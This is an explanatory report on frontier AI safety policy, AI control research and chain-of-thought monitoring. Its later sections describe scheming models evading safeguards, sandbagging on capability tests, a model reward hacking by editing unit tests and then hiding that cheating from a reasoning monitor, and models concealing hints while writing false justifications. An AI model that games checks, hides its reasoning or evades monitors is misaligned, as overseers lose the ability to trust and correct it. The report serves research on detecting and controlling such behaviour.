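Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests had proved much less decisive than it expected, which weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act. American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. A single company might also be unable to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national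 security agencies.

These reasons rest on an argument about competition. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, less careful developers might take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Williams and Freund accept that this problem is real, but point out that a company that believes this argument should be pressing harder for regulation, and that Anthropic seems to be doing less than its own reasoning calls for.

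They also report a justification that concerns the reliability of testing. Under the old policy, Anthropic ran and interpreted the tests itself, and declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced it to adopt very costly safeguards or to pause. It therefore had an incentive not to declare it. Removing the most serious consequence reduces the temptation to read an ambiguous result as safe, but it also means that the result has less effect on what the company does.

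Before version 3.0, Anthropic's policy required the company to explain how it had mitigated the risks of any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher there. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do this, but conceded that ruling the ability out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, although the policy didn't require one. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one, under which AI would have to compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. A model could now automate an entry-level researcher's job without triggering the old requirement, though the timing doesn't prove that Anthropic moved the threshold to avoid crossing it.

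Anthropic replaced the old commitments mostly with disclosure. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on its public models and some internal ones, in which it explains why it decided to go ahead with them. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress on them. Williams and Freund consider the reports a real advance because no other frontier company explains such decisions in a structured way. But Anthropic still sets the goals, judges the results and decides what to redact. It initially required outside review only under narrow conditions, but an April 2026 revision allowed the trust that helps govern the company to request a review in other cases.

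How much Anthropic gave up is open to dispute. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, writes in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company had always been able to revise its promises, including when competitors made no similar ones. He admits that outsiders could easily have concluded that its promises were binding. Williams and Freund note that the exception for competitors covered only an "extreme emergency" in 2023 and that the second version broadened it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, but they argue that, because of the promise, going ahead without adequate safeguards would have done more damage to its reputation. A pause would also have been a much more credible warning to the world than a report that describes a risk as too high and then justifies taking it.

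### What the laws require

By the time Anthropic loosened its policy, legislators had begun turning parts of such policies into law. Of the main measures, only the EU AI Act requires testing outright. Its Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models using standardised methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the regulator. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

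The Act leaves most of the detail to the general-purpose AI Code of Practice, which appeared in July 2025. Companies that sign it agree to write a safety framework, evaluate their models for specified risks, and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. They also agree to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must comply with the Act in some other way.

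The American state laws focus on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, all of these developers must report critical incidents and publish a basic report when they release a new or substantially modified model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that covers topics such as risk assessment, outside evaluation and the security of model weights.

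According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), developers must report a critical incident to New York State within 72 hours. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Every three months, the largest companies must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must also publish the results of their assessments when they release a model. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

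These disclosure rules indirectly encourage testing, since a company has to make an assessment before it can publish one. But they let the company decide which tests to run, how much effort to put into them, and what result would be unacceptable. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes a little further. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, it resembles the other two laws but adds independent audits of safety compliance. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but can't necessarily establish that the tests were good.

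| Measure | Duty to test | Duty to disclose | Outside check | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Documentation and serious incidents, to the regulator | The regulator can demand information and evaluate a model | Model duties since 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Details how signatories should test | Framework and model reports, to the regulator | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Published July 2025 |
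| California SB 53 | No prescribed test | Public framework; incidents within 15 days | No required audit | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | No prescribed test | Public framework and model reports; incidents within 72 hours | State review of frameworks | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California and New York | Similar to California and New York | Independent compliance audits | Start of 2027 |

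A new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help New York State review the frameworks that companies disclose. The centre could address the weakness of disclosure rules if its researchers get enough access to the models.

The US federal government has no comparable law, but in 2026 it began to intervene in model releases. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners because the government had asked for time to assess the model's capabilities. The public release followed on 9 July. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of concerns that they could carry out cyberattacks. Government testing had become a reason to delay a release, a much stronger role than the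 advisory one the British institute described in 2024.

Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would give this practice a legal basis. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates the SAFE AI Act as the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any internal or external use, and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would leave testing to independent organisations, and the MONITOR Act would also require a licence for each advanced model. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim considers a very long wait at the current pace of AI development. Meanwhile, the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

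### Uneven practice among developers

The companies that helped create these methods still use them more than most of their competitors do. The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) compares nine companies. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded the companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. The grades below cover two of the index's six areas, the quality of each company's framework and the tests it runs.

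| Company | Published framework? | Frameworks | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C+ |
| Meta | Yes | C- | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | D | D- |
| Z.ai | No | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F |
| Mistral | No | F | F |

xAI shows how little a framework can mean by itself. The company has published one with risk thresholds, but the reviewers found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment. They also found no data on whether its models could carry out AI research. Among the stronger companies, they criticised thresholds that rarely contain numbers, because outsiders can't tell what evidence would trigger a safeguard. They concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause.

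The reviewers found three gaps in testing at nearly every company. None had run a controlled trial with human participants on its current flagship model, as OpenAI had done with GPT-4. Almost none had obtained a genuinely independent review of its evaluations, and some paid their outside testers. Companies also did little to examine the risks of using a model internally before release. Only OpenAI disclosed how its external tests related to internal use, and it said the testers had finished only after the model was broadly used inside the company, so the tests would have come too late to prevent any harm from that use.

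These grades are expert opinions, and the experts don't come from every side of the debate. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. The reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator, relied mainly on public information and couldn't verify what companies told them. Four of the nine companies didn't answer the institute's survey, so some low grades may partly reflect missing answers. The absence of a published framework, however, is easy to check and doesn't depend on anyone's views about AI risk.

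Mistral, which came last overall, told Axios that the index penalises open models like its own. It said customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models and can add the safety controls they need. It also argued that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on those companies' power. This is a reasonable objection to judging every developer by the safeguards it operates itself, but a less persuasive one to testing for dangerous capabilities, because a developer can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it, and a customer who wants to misuse it has no reason to add controls.

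## Late 2023 to 2025: AI control becomes a research field

A capability test reassures a developer only while the model fails it. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, studied what a developer should do once the model passes. In December 2023 its researchers published a paper that tested AI control in a simple programming setting. A month later, *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* made the general argument for the approach. The researchers wanted companies to adopt control for powerful models, and they knew of no other research at the time that had explicitly tested safeguards against a model trying to defeat them.

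### The argument for control

Even thousands of tests may not reveal whether a model is scheming, because a scheming model has good reason to behave well in all of them. Redwood Research thinks that models may be able to fake good behavior more easily than people can detect the faking, and that no existing technique can determine whether a model is scheming. Studying a model's internal workings might one day make this possible, but Shah and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that such research couldn't yet check for a misaligned model that was pretending to have the aims its developers intended.

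A company that can't tell whether a model is scheming can still plan for the possibility. Some models don't need this treatment because they are too weak to scheme competently, and in early 2024 Redwood put GPT-4 in that group. Having such models matters a great deal to the argument, since a developer can use a weak but trusted model to help watch a stronger one. Redwood thought it "pretty obvious" that GPT-4 wasn't scheming, but wanted more people to investigate. If every model smarter than GPT-3 were secretly colluding against its developers, Redwood would be much more pessimistic about control.

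In control research, the developer asks whether a model could get past the safeguards if it tried, rather than whether it wants to do harm. This is a question about ability, so testers can investigate it by having the model try. *ControlConf 2026* (2026), a conference report, describes this shift as the most valuable thing about control. Redwood treats an ordinary dangerous-capability evaluation as a special case, a control test with no safeguards. If a model can't cause a disaster under those conditions, it can't cause one with safeguards in place.

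The question about ability is easier, but the model's aims still matter, because a scheming model might do badly on purpose when testers measure how well it can attack. Testers therefore need measurements that hold up against sabotage. The red team must also attack at least as well as the model could, which Redwood thinks people can do for models of roughly human ability. A red team knows how the safeguards work, can spend months planning and can learn from its failures, while a model that fails once may not get another chance.

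Even so, Redwood allows for the possibility that the tests themselves might be flawed. If a control test put the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model at just under 1%, Redwood would guess that the real figure was 5% to 20%. That range assumes the model is scheming, so if the developer put the chance of scheming at one in ten, the overall risk would be 0.5% to 2%. Control is therefore most valuable when developers have also had some success in giving models good aims, because a scheming model causes a catastrophe only if both efforts fail.

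Redwood also sets a limited goal for the safeguards, which is to catch a scheming model before it causes a catastrophe. It counts this as a win, arguing that people would then know they had a serious problem and would be much more likely to shut the model down until they had solved it. This part of the argument is less secure than the rest because it depends on how companies behave. A company under commercial pressure might keep using a model it had caught scheming. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to drop its commitment to pause makes it harder to assume that a developer would stop.

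### Where the argument stops

AI control applies to models strong enough to be useful but too weak to defeat the safeguards. Redwood Research defines a "transformatively useful" model as one that could substantially reduce the danger from later AI systems, probably by making research and some other work many times faster, perhaps 30 times. It calls models "uncontrollable" if they are so good at evading safeguards or sabotaging tests that controlling them isn't feasible. Redwood expects companies to build models that are both transformatively useful and very dangerous before they build uncontrollable ones.

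A model useful enough to greatly speed up research would also be dangerous, because it would have to make complicated plans, write software and understand its own situation, and those abilities would also help it gain power. The claim that such a model would still be controllable is more doubtful. Redwood concedes that control would probably fail against a model with hacking or persuasion skills so far above human level that a team of people couldn't match or understand its work even given months.

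Redwood wrote that early useful models probably wouldn't be like that, because most of the useful work doesn't require such extreme skills and language models' strengths and weaknesses had so far roughly resembled people's. It acknowledged that it was generalising from few examples, and said its confidence in control came mostly from thinking through many cases, in each of which a model could win under some conditions. Models have since become much better at hacking, so developers can't treat Redwood's expectation as settled. But outclassing a whole team of experts is much harder than passing the cybersecurity tests of 2025.

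The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* similarly explains that control methods don't reliably work once checking the model becomes too hard for human auditors. Redwood makes the same point about using weaker, trusted AI models to help with the checking. If the most powerful model becomes too much more capable than these checkers, they can no longer tell what it is doing. Developers would then need some way to ensure that its aims were good.

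Control could also work for only a short time. Redwood warns that a company building stronger models as fast as it can might go from a transformatively useful model to an uncontrollable one in less than a year. Redwood hopes that a few leading developers will be one to three years ahead of everyone else and will spend that time using controllable models instead of building stronger ones.

Developers might not lose much by waiting. Suppose researchers without AI help would need 30 years to make all earlier safety work obsolete, and that people need three months to set up the safeguards. A model that speeds up research 30-fold would finish the work in one year, or 15 months including the setup. A model that speeds it up 3,000-fold would finish in under four days, but the setup would still take three months. The second model is 100 times faster, but including setup it finishes in about a fifth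 of the time, and it may be much more dangerous. The 15 months would fit within a two-year lead but not a one-year lead, so a developer with a close competitor might still be tempted to use the faster model.

### From one organisation to several

In April 2024 Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood explained their approach in a long podcast interview, *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt*. Mark Xu's *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* then argued that control was much more tractable than alignment (the effort to give models the right aims), partly because newcomers could draw on long experience with related problems, such as stopping insiders from stealing data and protecting national security secrets.

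Google DeepMind then wrote the concern into its safety policy. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, dealt mainly with misuse by people. Version 2.0, published as *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) on 4 February 2025, about 14 months after Redwood's paper, added a section on "deceptive alignment", which the company defines as AI systems deliberately undermining human control. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, name Redwood and Apollo Research as advisers on the section.

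The policy sets two warning levels for what Google DeepMind calls instrumental reasoning. A model reaches Level 1 when its understanding of its circumstances and its ability to act stealthily are good enough that, without further safeguards, the company couldn't rule out a serious loss of human control. Google DeepMind would respond by having an automated monitor read the model's chain of thought in high-stakes uses. At Level 2, the model could undermine control even under such monitoring. The policy doesn't specify a safeguard for Level 2 and leaves it to "future work".

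Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) confirms that the company didn't expect monitoring to be enough in the long term. The policy also took no position on how likely deceptive alignment was, and Google DeepMind said its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Control was now part of a company's safety framework, but mostly as a plan for possible future models.

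Two months later, Shah and colleagues gave control a larger role in Google DeepMind's approach to safety. The company's first line of defence is to train models to have the intended aims. The second, often called AI control, is to limit the damage if that training fails. Google DeepMind considered it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030, so it favoured measures that it could add quickly to existing systems. It also thought that a company could restrict an AI system's access more precisely than a human employee's, because the system would probably do more specialised work.

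Shah and colleagues warned that developers might soon be unable to argue that a model was too weak to cause severe harm. Developers would then have to argue that they would notice a harmful action and correct it in time, even if the AI systems monitoring the model were misaligned and chose not to report it. Shah and colleagues described the paper as a research agenda with many open problems, so it didn't commit Google DeepMind to any particular safeguard.

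By then control researchers had held their first conference, ControlConf, in London on 27 and 28 March 2025. Redwood, the UK AI Security Institute and the research nonprofit FAR.AI organised it. According to *London ControlConf 2025* (2025), it brought together researchers from frontier companies, governments, nonprofits and universities, along with specialists in policy and information security. Many were new to the subject, and the organisers wanted them to discuss basic questions such as how ambitious control should be. Fabien Roger spoke about the difficulty of using control in real products, and Steve Kelly discussed its relationship to computer security.

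The field was still small. *ControlConf 2026* says that at about this time it consisted of scattered papers, a few blog posts, and dedicated teams at the UK institute and Anthropic. The second conference, in April 2026, had 200 participants.

On 11 April 2025, the British institute's team published a paper proposing five levels of control for increasingly capable models. AISI's *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?* summarises it. Earlier researchers had designed safeguards to withstand the best attacks that people could think of. The institute argued that models in the near future wouldn't be able to carry out such attacks, so developers could use cheaper safeguards suited to what a model could do. Control would then depend on capability tests, and the safeguards would be too weak if testers underestimated the model. At the highest level, where models are vastly better at scheming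 than people, the institute thought effective control would require fundamental breakthroughs.

The institute also argued that companies already practised a basic form of control when they required human approval for important actions or had a red team attack their safeguards. Its team planned to make the tests more realistic by copying AI companies' code and infrastructure. It also wanted to measure how accurately people could spot unsafe behaviour under time pressure. Even with a working monitor, control fails if tired reviewers miss most of what it sends them. The institute's job advertisement *Sub Team Lead* describes a Control Red Team that grew out of this research and partners with AI companies.

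Google DeepMind revised its policy again in September 2025, and version 3.0 covered misaligned models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down (Google DeepMind, 2025). But the *Frontier Safety Framework* still described the warning levels for misalignment as exploratory and "for illustration only", and set no explicit criteria for how much risk was acceptable at those levels. Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) reports that the company later turned its second line of defence into a 35-page plan for treating its own AI agents as possible rogue insiders.

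### Wentworth's objection

In January 2025, John Wentworth argued in *The Case Against AI Control Research* that control research addressed only a small part of the danger. In his view, control researchers study deliberate scheming by the first AI models useful enough to transform research, while most of the risk comes from other failures and from stronger systems.

Wentworth uses a simplified picture in which AI of roughly human ability comes first, followed by superintelligence far more capable than people. He expects superintelligence to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless people solve some hard alignment problems before building it. He thinks the earlier AI is much less likely to cause such a catastrophe itself, and that what matters is whether it helps people solve those problems in time.

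He thinks the most typical failure involves "slop", his term for work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. A company asks its early AI how to align a superintelligence, and the AI produces a plausible plan with a serious flaw. The company's researchers don't notice the flaw because all their experience is with weaker systems, and they can't build a superintelligence to test the plan without risking everyone's lives, so they go ahead. Since the AI never schemed, the company's safeguards against scheming could have worked perfectly without changing the outcome.

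The same result can happen in many other ways. An AI that tends to flatter its users might argue that the researchers' favourite ideas will work. If they ask it to criticise its own plan, it might give reassuring arguments with subtle flaws. The company's leaders might want a safety team only for appearances, or a large organisation might carry out a crude version of a good plan. Someone might also examine the AI and correctly conclude that it isn't scheming, but that wouldn't improve its advice.

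In the discussion that followed, Wentworth pointed out that existing models do their most impressive work in areas such as mathematics and programming competitions, where people can easily check the answers. Where checking is hard, human evaluators have predictable biases, and training rewards a model for appealing to those biases. An AI could therefore make real breakthroughs in other sciences and still produce slop about alignment.

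Wentworth also thought control research was unlikely to teach lessons that would help with superintelligence later, and noted that control researchers mostly don't expect their methods to carry over. He argued that having several generations of AI between the first useful systems and superintelligence would not help, since each generation would have to help align the next. He accepted 2% to 20% as a sensible range for the chance that early AI schemes successfully, but he thought the total risk was much larger.

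### Replies from control researchers

Shlegeris called the essay a reasonable account of control's main limitations but didn't think it justified giving control less than about 20% of all safety research effort. He thought preventing early AI from escaping or sabotaging research on a large scale was valuable under a wide range of assumptions. For example, scheming AI systems that escaped might push developers into building a superintelligence they couldn't control and would otherwise have avoided.

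Shlegeris also thought Wentworth had defined control too narrowly. It includes getting useful research out of a model that is trying to sabotage that research, though researchers had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes because that was technically simpler. He expected control to reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" models too. But he agreed that control doesn't cover getting good research out of a model that isn't scheming, which is the situation in the typical failure Wentworth described. Shlegeris defended work on scheming well, but he didn't answer the worry about slop.

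Other commenters questioned how much early AI would have to achieve. One, who develops safety evaluations, argued that it would only need to help build successors at least as trustworthy as people, which is notably easier than solving the alignment of superintelligence, and that those successors could continue the work. The commenter thought scheming might be the main obstacle. If so, control would protect a critical step, but people would still have to judge whether the successors were trustworthy, and slop could mislead them there too.

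Another commenter tested Wentworth's argument with made-up numbers. Suppose early AI carries a 10% risk of disaster and superintelligence a 99% risk. The chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. If a billion dollars spent on control halves the early risk to 5%, the chance of surviving both rises to 0.95%. If the money instead goes to alignment and lowers the later risk to 98%, the chance rises to 1.8%. The commenter concluded that both were worth funding because so much was at stake.

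These numbers, however, support Wentworth's view on priorities. The money spent on alignment adds 18 times as much to the chance of survival, and even eliminating the early risk would add only a tenth of a percentage point. Control looks much better if success at the early stage also makes the later one safer. Suppose well-controlled AI did enough sound research to reduce the later risk from 99% to 90%. With the early risk at 5%, the chance of survival would then be 0.95 × 0.10, or 9.5%. Redwood hopes for this kind of effect, but Wentworth doubts it because he doesn't think people could tell sound research from slop.

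About eight months after the original exchange, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their point of disagreement but hadn't debated it. He expected scheming in early AI to be either unlikely or easier to fix than other problems, while Shlegeris expected the opposite, and neither had made a detailed case for his view.

Some critics worried that control, by making untrustworthy AI more useful, could help companies build superintelligence sooner and leave safety research further behind. Shlegeris replied that this objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options, though he admitted that this doesn't make it wrong. He thought giving developers safer ways to get useful work from AI was a good bet. He added that control isn't a complete plan, and Redwood had written that developers shouldn't expect it to work on wildly superintelligent systems.

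Some also worried that control, by preventing small disasters, might prevent the alarm that would make people take larger ones seriously. Defenders answered that alignment research could have the same effect, and that safeguards might catch an AI misbehaving and so provide evidence of the danger.

One commenter also objected on moral grounds, fearing that companies would build a vast system of surveillance and forced labour for AI systems that didn't want to work for them. Control researchers were sympathetic, but thought the techniques they had in mind were objectionable only if it was wrong to frustrate an AI's desire to take over. They also wanted developers to learn what AI systems prefer and try to satisfy those preferences, for instance by preserving a model's weights so that people could compensate it later.

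## 2022 to March 2026: reading the reasoning of AI models

In February 2025, Google DeepMind added deceptive alignment to its safety policy and proposed a monitor that reads the model's chain of thought as the main safeguard. The idea was then two and a half years old. When it first appeared, users got a chain of thought by telling a chatbot to "think step by step". Researchers had found that models solved more problems if they wrote out the steps first. This technique, chain-of-thought prompting, also produced reasoning in ordinary language that anyone could read.

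### The first proposal and the first doubts

On 3 August 2022, Tamera Lanham, an engineer who had moved into AI safety, published *Externalized reasoning oversight* on LessWrong. She proposed having a language model reason in text and supervising it through that text. An overseer could then learn something about how the model reached its decisions without decoding the billions of numbers inside it. One commenter suggested having many other models, including smaller ones, check the text, but acknowledged that these models might coordinate to let something harmful through.

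The proposal works only if the text is related to how the model reaches its answer. A model might settle on an answer at once and then write a plausible argument for it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature, such as worked examples in which the right answer was always the same letter. The feature affected the models' answers but didn't appear in their chains of thought, according to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay critical of how people interpret such results.

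Lanham, by then at Anthropic, worked on a more direct test. She and her colleagues cut a model's reasoning short, added a mistake to it, reworded it or replaced it with dots, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer when dots replace its reasoning, it didn't need the reasoning. According to *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a July 2023 summary of two Anthropic papers, models sometimes ignored what they had written and sometimes relied on it, depending on the task and the size of the model.

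### Why reasoning models were different

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, began to make long written reasoning standard in frontier models. To train such a model, developers give it problems, let it write at length before answering, and reward it when the final result is good. This reinforcement learning makes the kinds of reasoning that led to good results more likely, but nobody grades the reasoning itself.

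This makes the text different from the step-by-step answers of 2022. Those steps were part of a chatbot's reply, so the model was trained to make them look helpful and harmless, like everything else it wrote. Korbak and colleagues compare a reasoning model's chain of thought to its activations, the numbers it computes internally, because training affects both mainly through their contribution to the result. The chain of thought can therefore contain things the model has been trained to keep out of its answers, such as a plan to cheat.

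The training also favours text that helps the model reach the answer. On hard tasks, this text serves as the model's working memory. Korbak and colleagues add that people can usually understand it because models learn to write from human language, though further training could change this.

### Catching a model that cheats on its tests

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (10 March 2025) describes an early large test of the idea on a frontier model. OpenAI was training a reasoning model of the same class as o1 on programming tasks. The model received partly finished software and had to make it pass its unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code works. Because the model could read and edit the files, it could earn the reward either by finishing the software or by tampering with the tests. Researchers call such tampering reward hacking.

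OpenAI used GPT-4o, an older model without this kind of training, as the monitor and gave it a simple prompt describing what to look for. GPT-4o read the monitored model's chain of thought, actions and outputs, and caught many attempts to subvert the tests. In one case the monitored model wrote that it could skip every test by defining a particular function, then added that function to a configuration file. During training it also found two hacks that worked in nearly all the tasks. Each time, cheating rose sharply until the researchers noticed and fixed the flaw.

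To find out how much the reasoning contributed, OpenAI compared this monitor with one that saw only the actions. The monitor with access to the reasoning caught far more cheating and missed almost nothing that the actions-only monitor caught. The advantage should grow as models write more code, because a planted bug is hard to find in 10,000 new lines but easy to suspect if the model has written down its plan to cheat. The comparison covers only cheating that at least one monitor flagged, so it doesn't measure how much both missed.

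Because the monitor detected cheating so well, OpenAI tried using it in training, lowering the model's reward whenever its reasoning triggered the monitor. The model cheated less than one trained without the penalty and completed more tasks properly. But it still cheated, and the monitor now missed almost all of the cheating. In one example, the model discussed several possible causes of a bug and the files to look at in its reasoning, then replaced the check in the test with an instruction that does nothing, so the test passed automatically.

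The penalty had this effect because a model can avoid it either by not cheating or by not writing about cheating, and the monitor can't tell which the model has done. In these experiments, OpenAI let the monitor see only the reasoning, to study that signal on its own. A monitor that also saw the edited test might well have caught the example above. The result therefore shows that a developer can remove the evidence of cheating from the chain of thought by training against it, but not that other methods would fail to detect the cheating.

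OpenAI advised developers not to apply strong optimization pressure to the chains of thought of frontier models. This has a commercial drawback, because unrestricted reasoning may contain material unfit for customers. OpenAI suggested having a separate model write a cleaned-up summary for customers and leaving the original unrestricted.

### Hints that models use without mentioning them

Less than a month later, Anthropic published more discouraging results. It gave multiple-choice questions to its Claude 3.7 Sonnet and to R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, then asked the same questions with a hint added. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Reasoning for No Reason*, the hints took six forms. They included a statement that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, fake metadata containing the answer, and a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system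 and could decide whether to use the answer it found there. When a model used the hint, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned it.

Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and R1 in 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the figures were 41% and 19%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average, so the models weren't leaving it out for brevity. Anthropic then trained Claude to make better use of its reasoning on difficult mathematics and programming problems, hoping it would mention more of what influenced it. The rate rose at first, by a relative 63% on one test and 41% on another, but levelled off at 28% and 20%.

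In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The model learned to do this in more than 99% of cases. In most scenarios, it mentioned using the hints less than 2% of the time, and it often wrote a false argument for the wrong answer instead.

The written reasoning of OpenAI's model had revealed its cheating, while that of Anthropic's almost never did. The tasks probably account for much of the difference. Making a set of tests skip itself requires a model to work out which function to write and where to put it, whereas following a hint only requires copying a letter. Anthropic acknowledged that its quizzes weren't hard enough to require written reasoning, and that harder tasks might make the true reasoning difficult to leave out.

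METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tests this explanation. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. Some stated the answer outright, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002. METR also replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard mathematics problems whose answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses very unlikely. It used only problems that the model had failed ten times out of ten without a clue, so if the model got one right with a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue.

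METR also measured whether each model could solve a clue without writing anything down. Among 21,272 runs with clues too complex for that, it found only three in which a model might have neither shown the steps of its reasoning nor mentioned the clue. This standard is more lenient than Anthropic's. For example, METR imagined a model that correctly works out 7 + 8 × 2 but claims to have seen the sum in a dream. Anthropic's standard would count this reasoning as unfaithful because the claim is false, but METR's would accept it because it includes every step. When METR checked only whether models mentioned the clue, they often did not, even when the clue was complex.

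For safety, it matters more whether a reader can tell how the model reached its answer. METR gave OpenAI's o3 each problem with a model's reasoning and answer, but not the clue, and asked whether that model had solved the problem itself. o3 flagged 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used a clue, and correctly cleared 96.2% of the others. It caught 99% even when the clue was so simple that the model didn't need written reasoning to understand it. When a model struggles with a hard problem in its chain of thought and then suddenly arrives at the right number, that is evidence it used a clue, even if it never mentions one.

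These results are encouraging, but METR had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to rely on the clues. Without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time. The prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more often. METR therefore had expert prompt writers spend 119 hours trying to make the reasoning misleading, and it describes its results as robust to "modest" efforts of this kind. A model that had learned in training to hide its reasoning would be a harder test.

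### Incomplete or unfaithful?

A chain of thought that leaves out a hint may still describe the rest of the reasoning correctly. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests treat incomplete accounts as false ones. A Transformer spreads its computation over many parts at once, so a short account in words has to leave some of it out.

Zaman and Srivastava repeated the usual hint test on three small open models. By that measure, at least 80% of the chains of thought were unfaithful for every model and type of hint. They then examined the failures with other methods and found that much of the supposedly unfaithful text did influence the answer. When they replaced the reasoning with dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. They also made the models unlearn individual reasoning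 steps, which changed the smallest model's answer in at least half of the cases they could test.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 responses to each question. Among the responses that followed the hint, they calculated the chance that at least one of *k* would mention it. With the Stanford professor's hint, this chance reached almost 90% for one model at 16 responses. They take this as a sign that the model could describe the hint's influence but often left it out for lack of space. Extra responses made little difference when the hints were in metadata or visual markers.

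The 90% figure offers limited reassurance about monitoring, because a monitor in use has to judge the one chain of thought that led to the action, and mentions of the hint in other attempts don't help it. If all questions were alike and each response had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses would be 1 − 0.87^16, or about 89%. The other tests have a similar limit. They show that the text affected the answer, but the text could still give a misleading account of it. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that a missing hint doesn't by itself prove the reasoning unfaithful, and their results support this, at least for small models.

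### The position paper of July 2025

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues collected the arguments for and against CoT monitoring in a paper with 41 authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute. They called CoT monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity", and much of the paper explains how developers could lose it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, endorsed the paper.

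Training against a monitor, as OpenAI had done, is the most obvious way to make a model's reasoning less useful for monitoring, but there are others. A developer might reward shorter or tidier reasoning for commercial reasons. Even if it rewards only the final answer, the same parts of the model may produce the reasoning and the answer, so training answers to look good can also change the reasoning. A developer that uses a monitor to find and fix flaws in its training tasks may, over several generations, favour models whose cheating the monitor doesn't catch. More reinforcement learning could also unintentionally make the reasoning drift away from readable English.

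New designs could let models reason without text. Researchers have built experimental models that do long reasoning in their internal numbers, which is called latent reasoning. Such a model might write nothing about its plan. Korbak and colleagues recommend that a developer consider this loss of monitorability before adopting such a design and, if it releases the model, explain its decision in the system card. Likewise, if monitorability declines during a training run, the developer might go back to an earlier version of the model.

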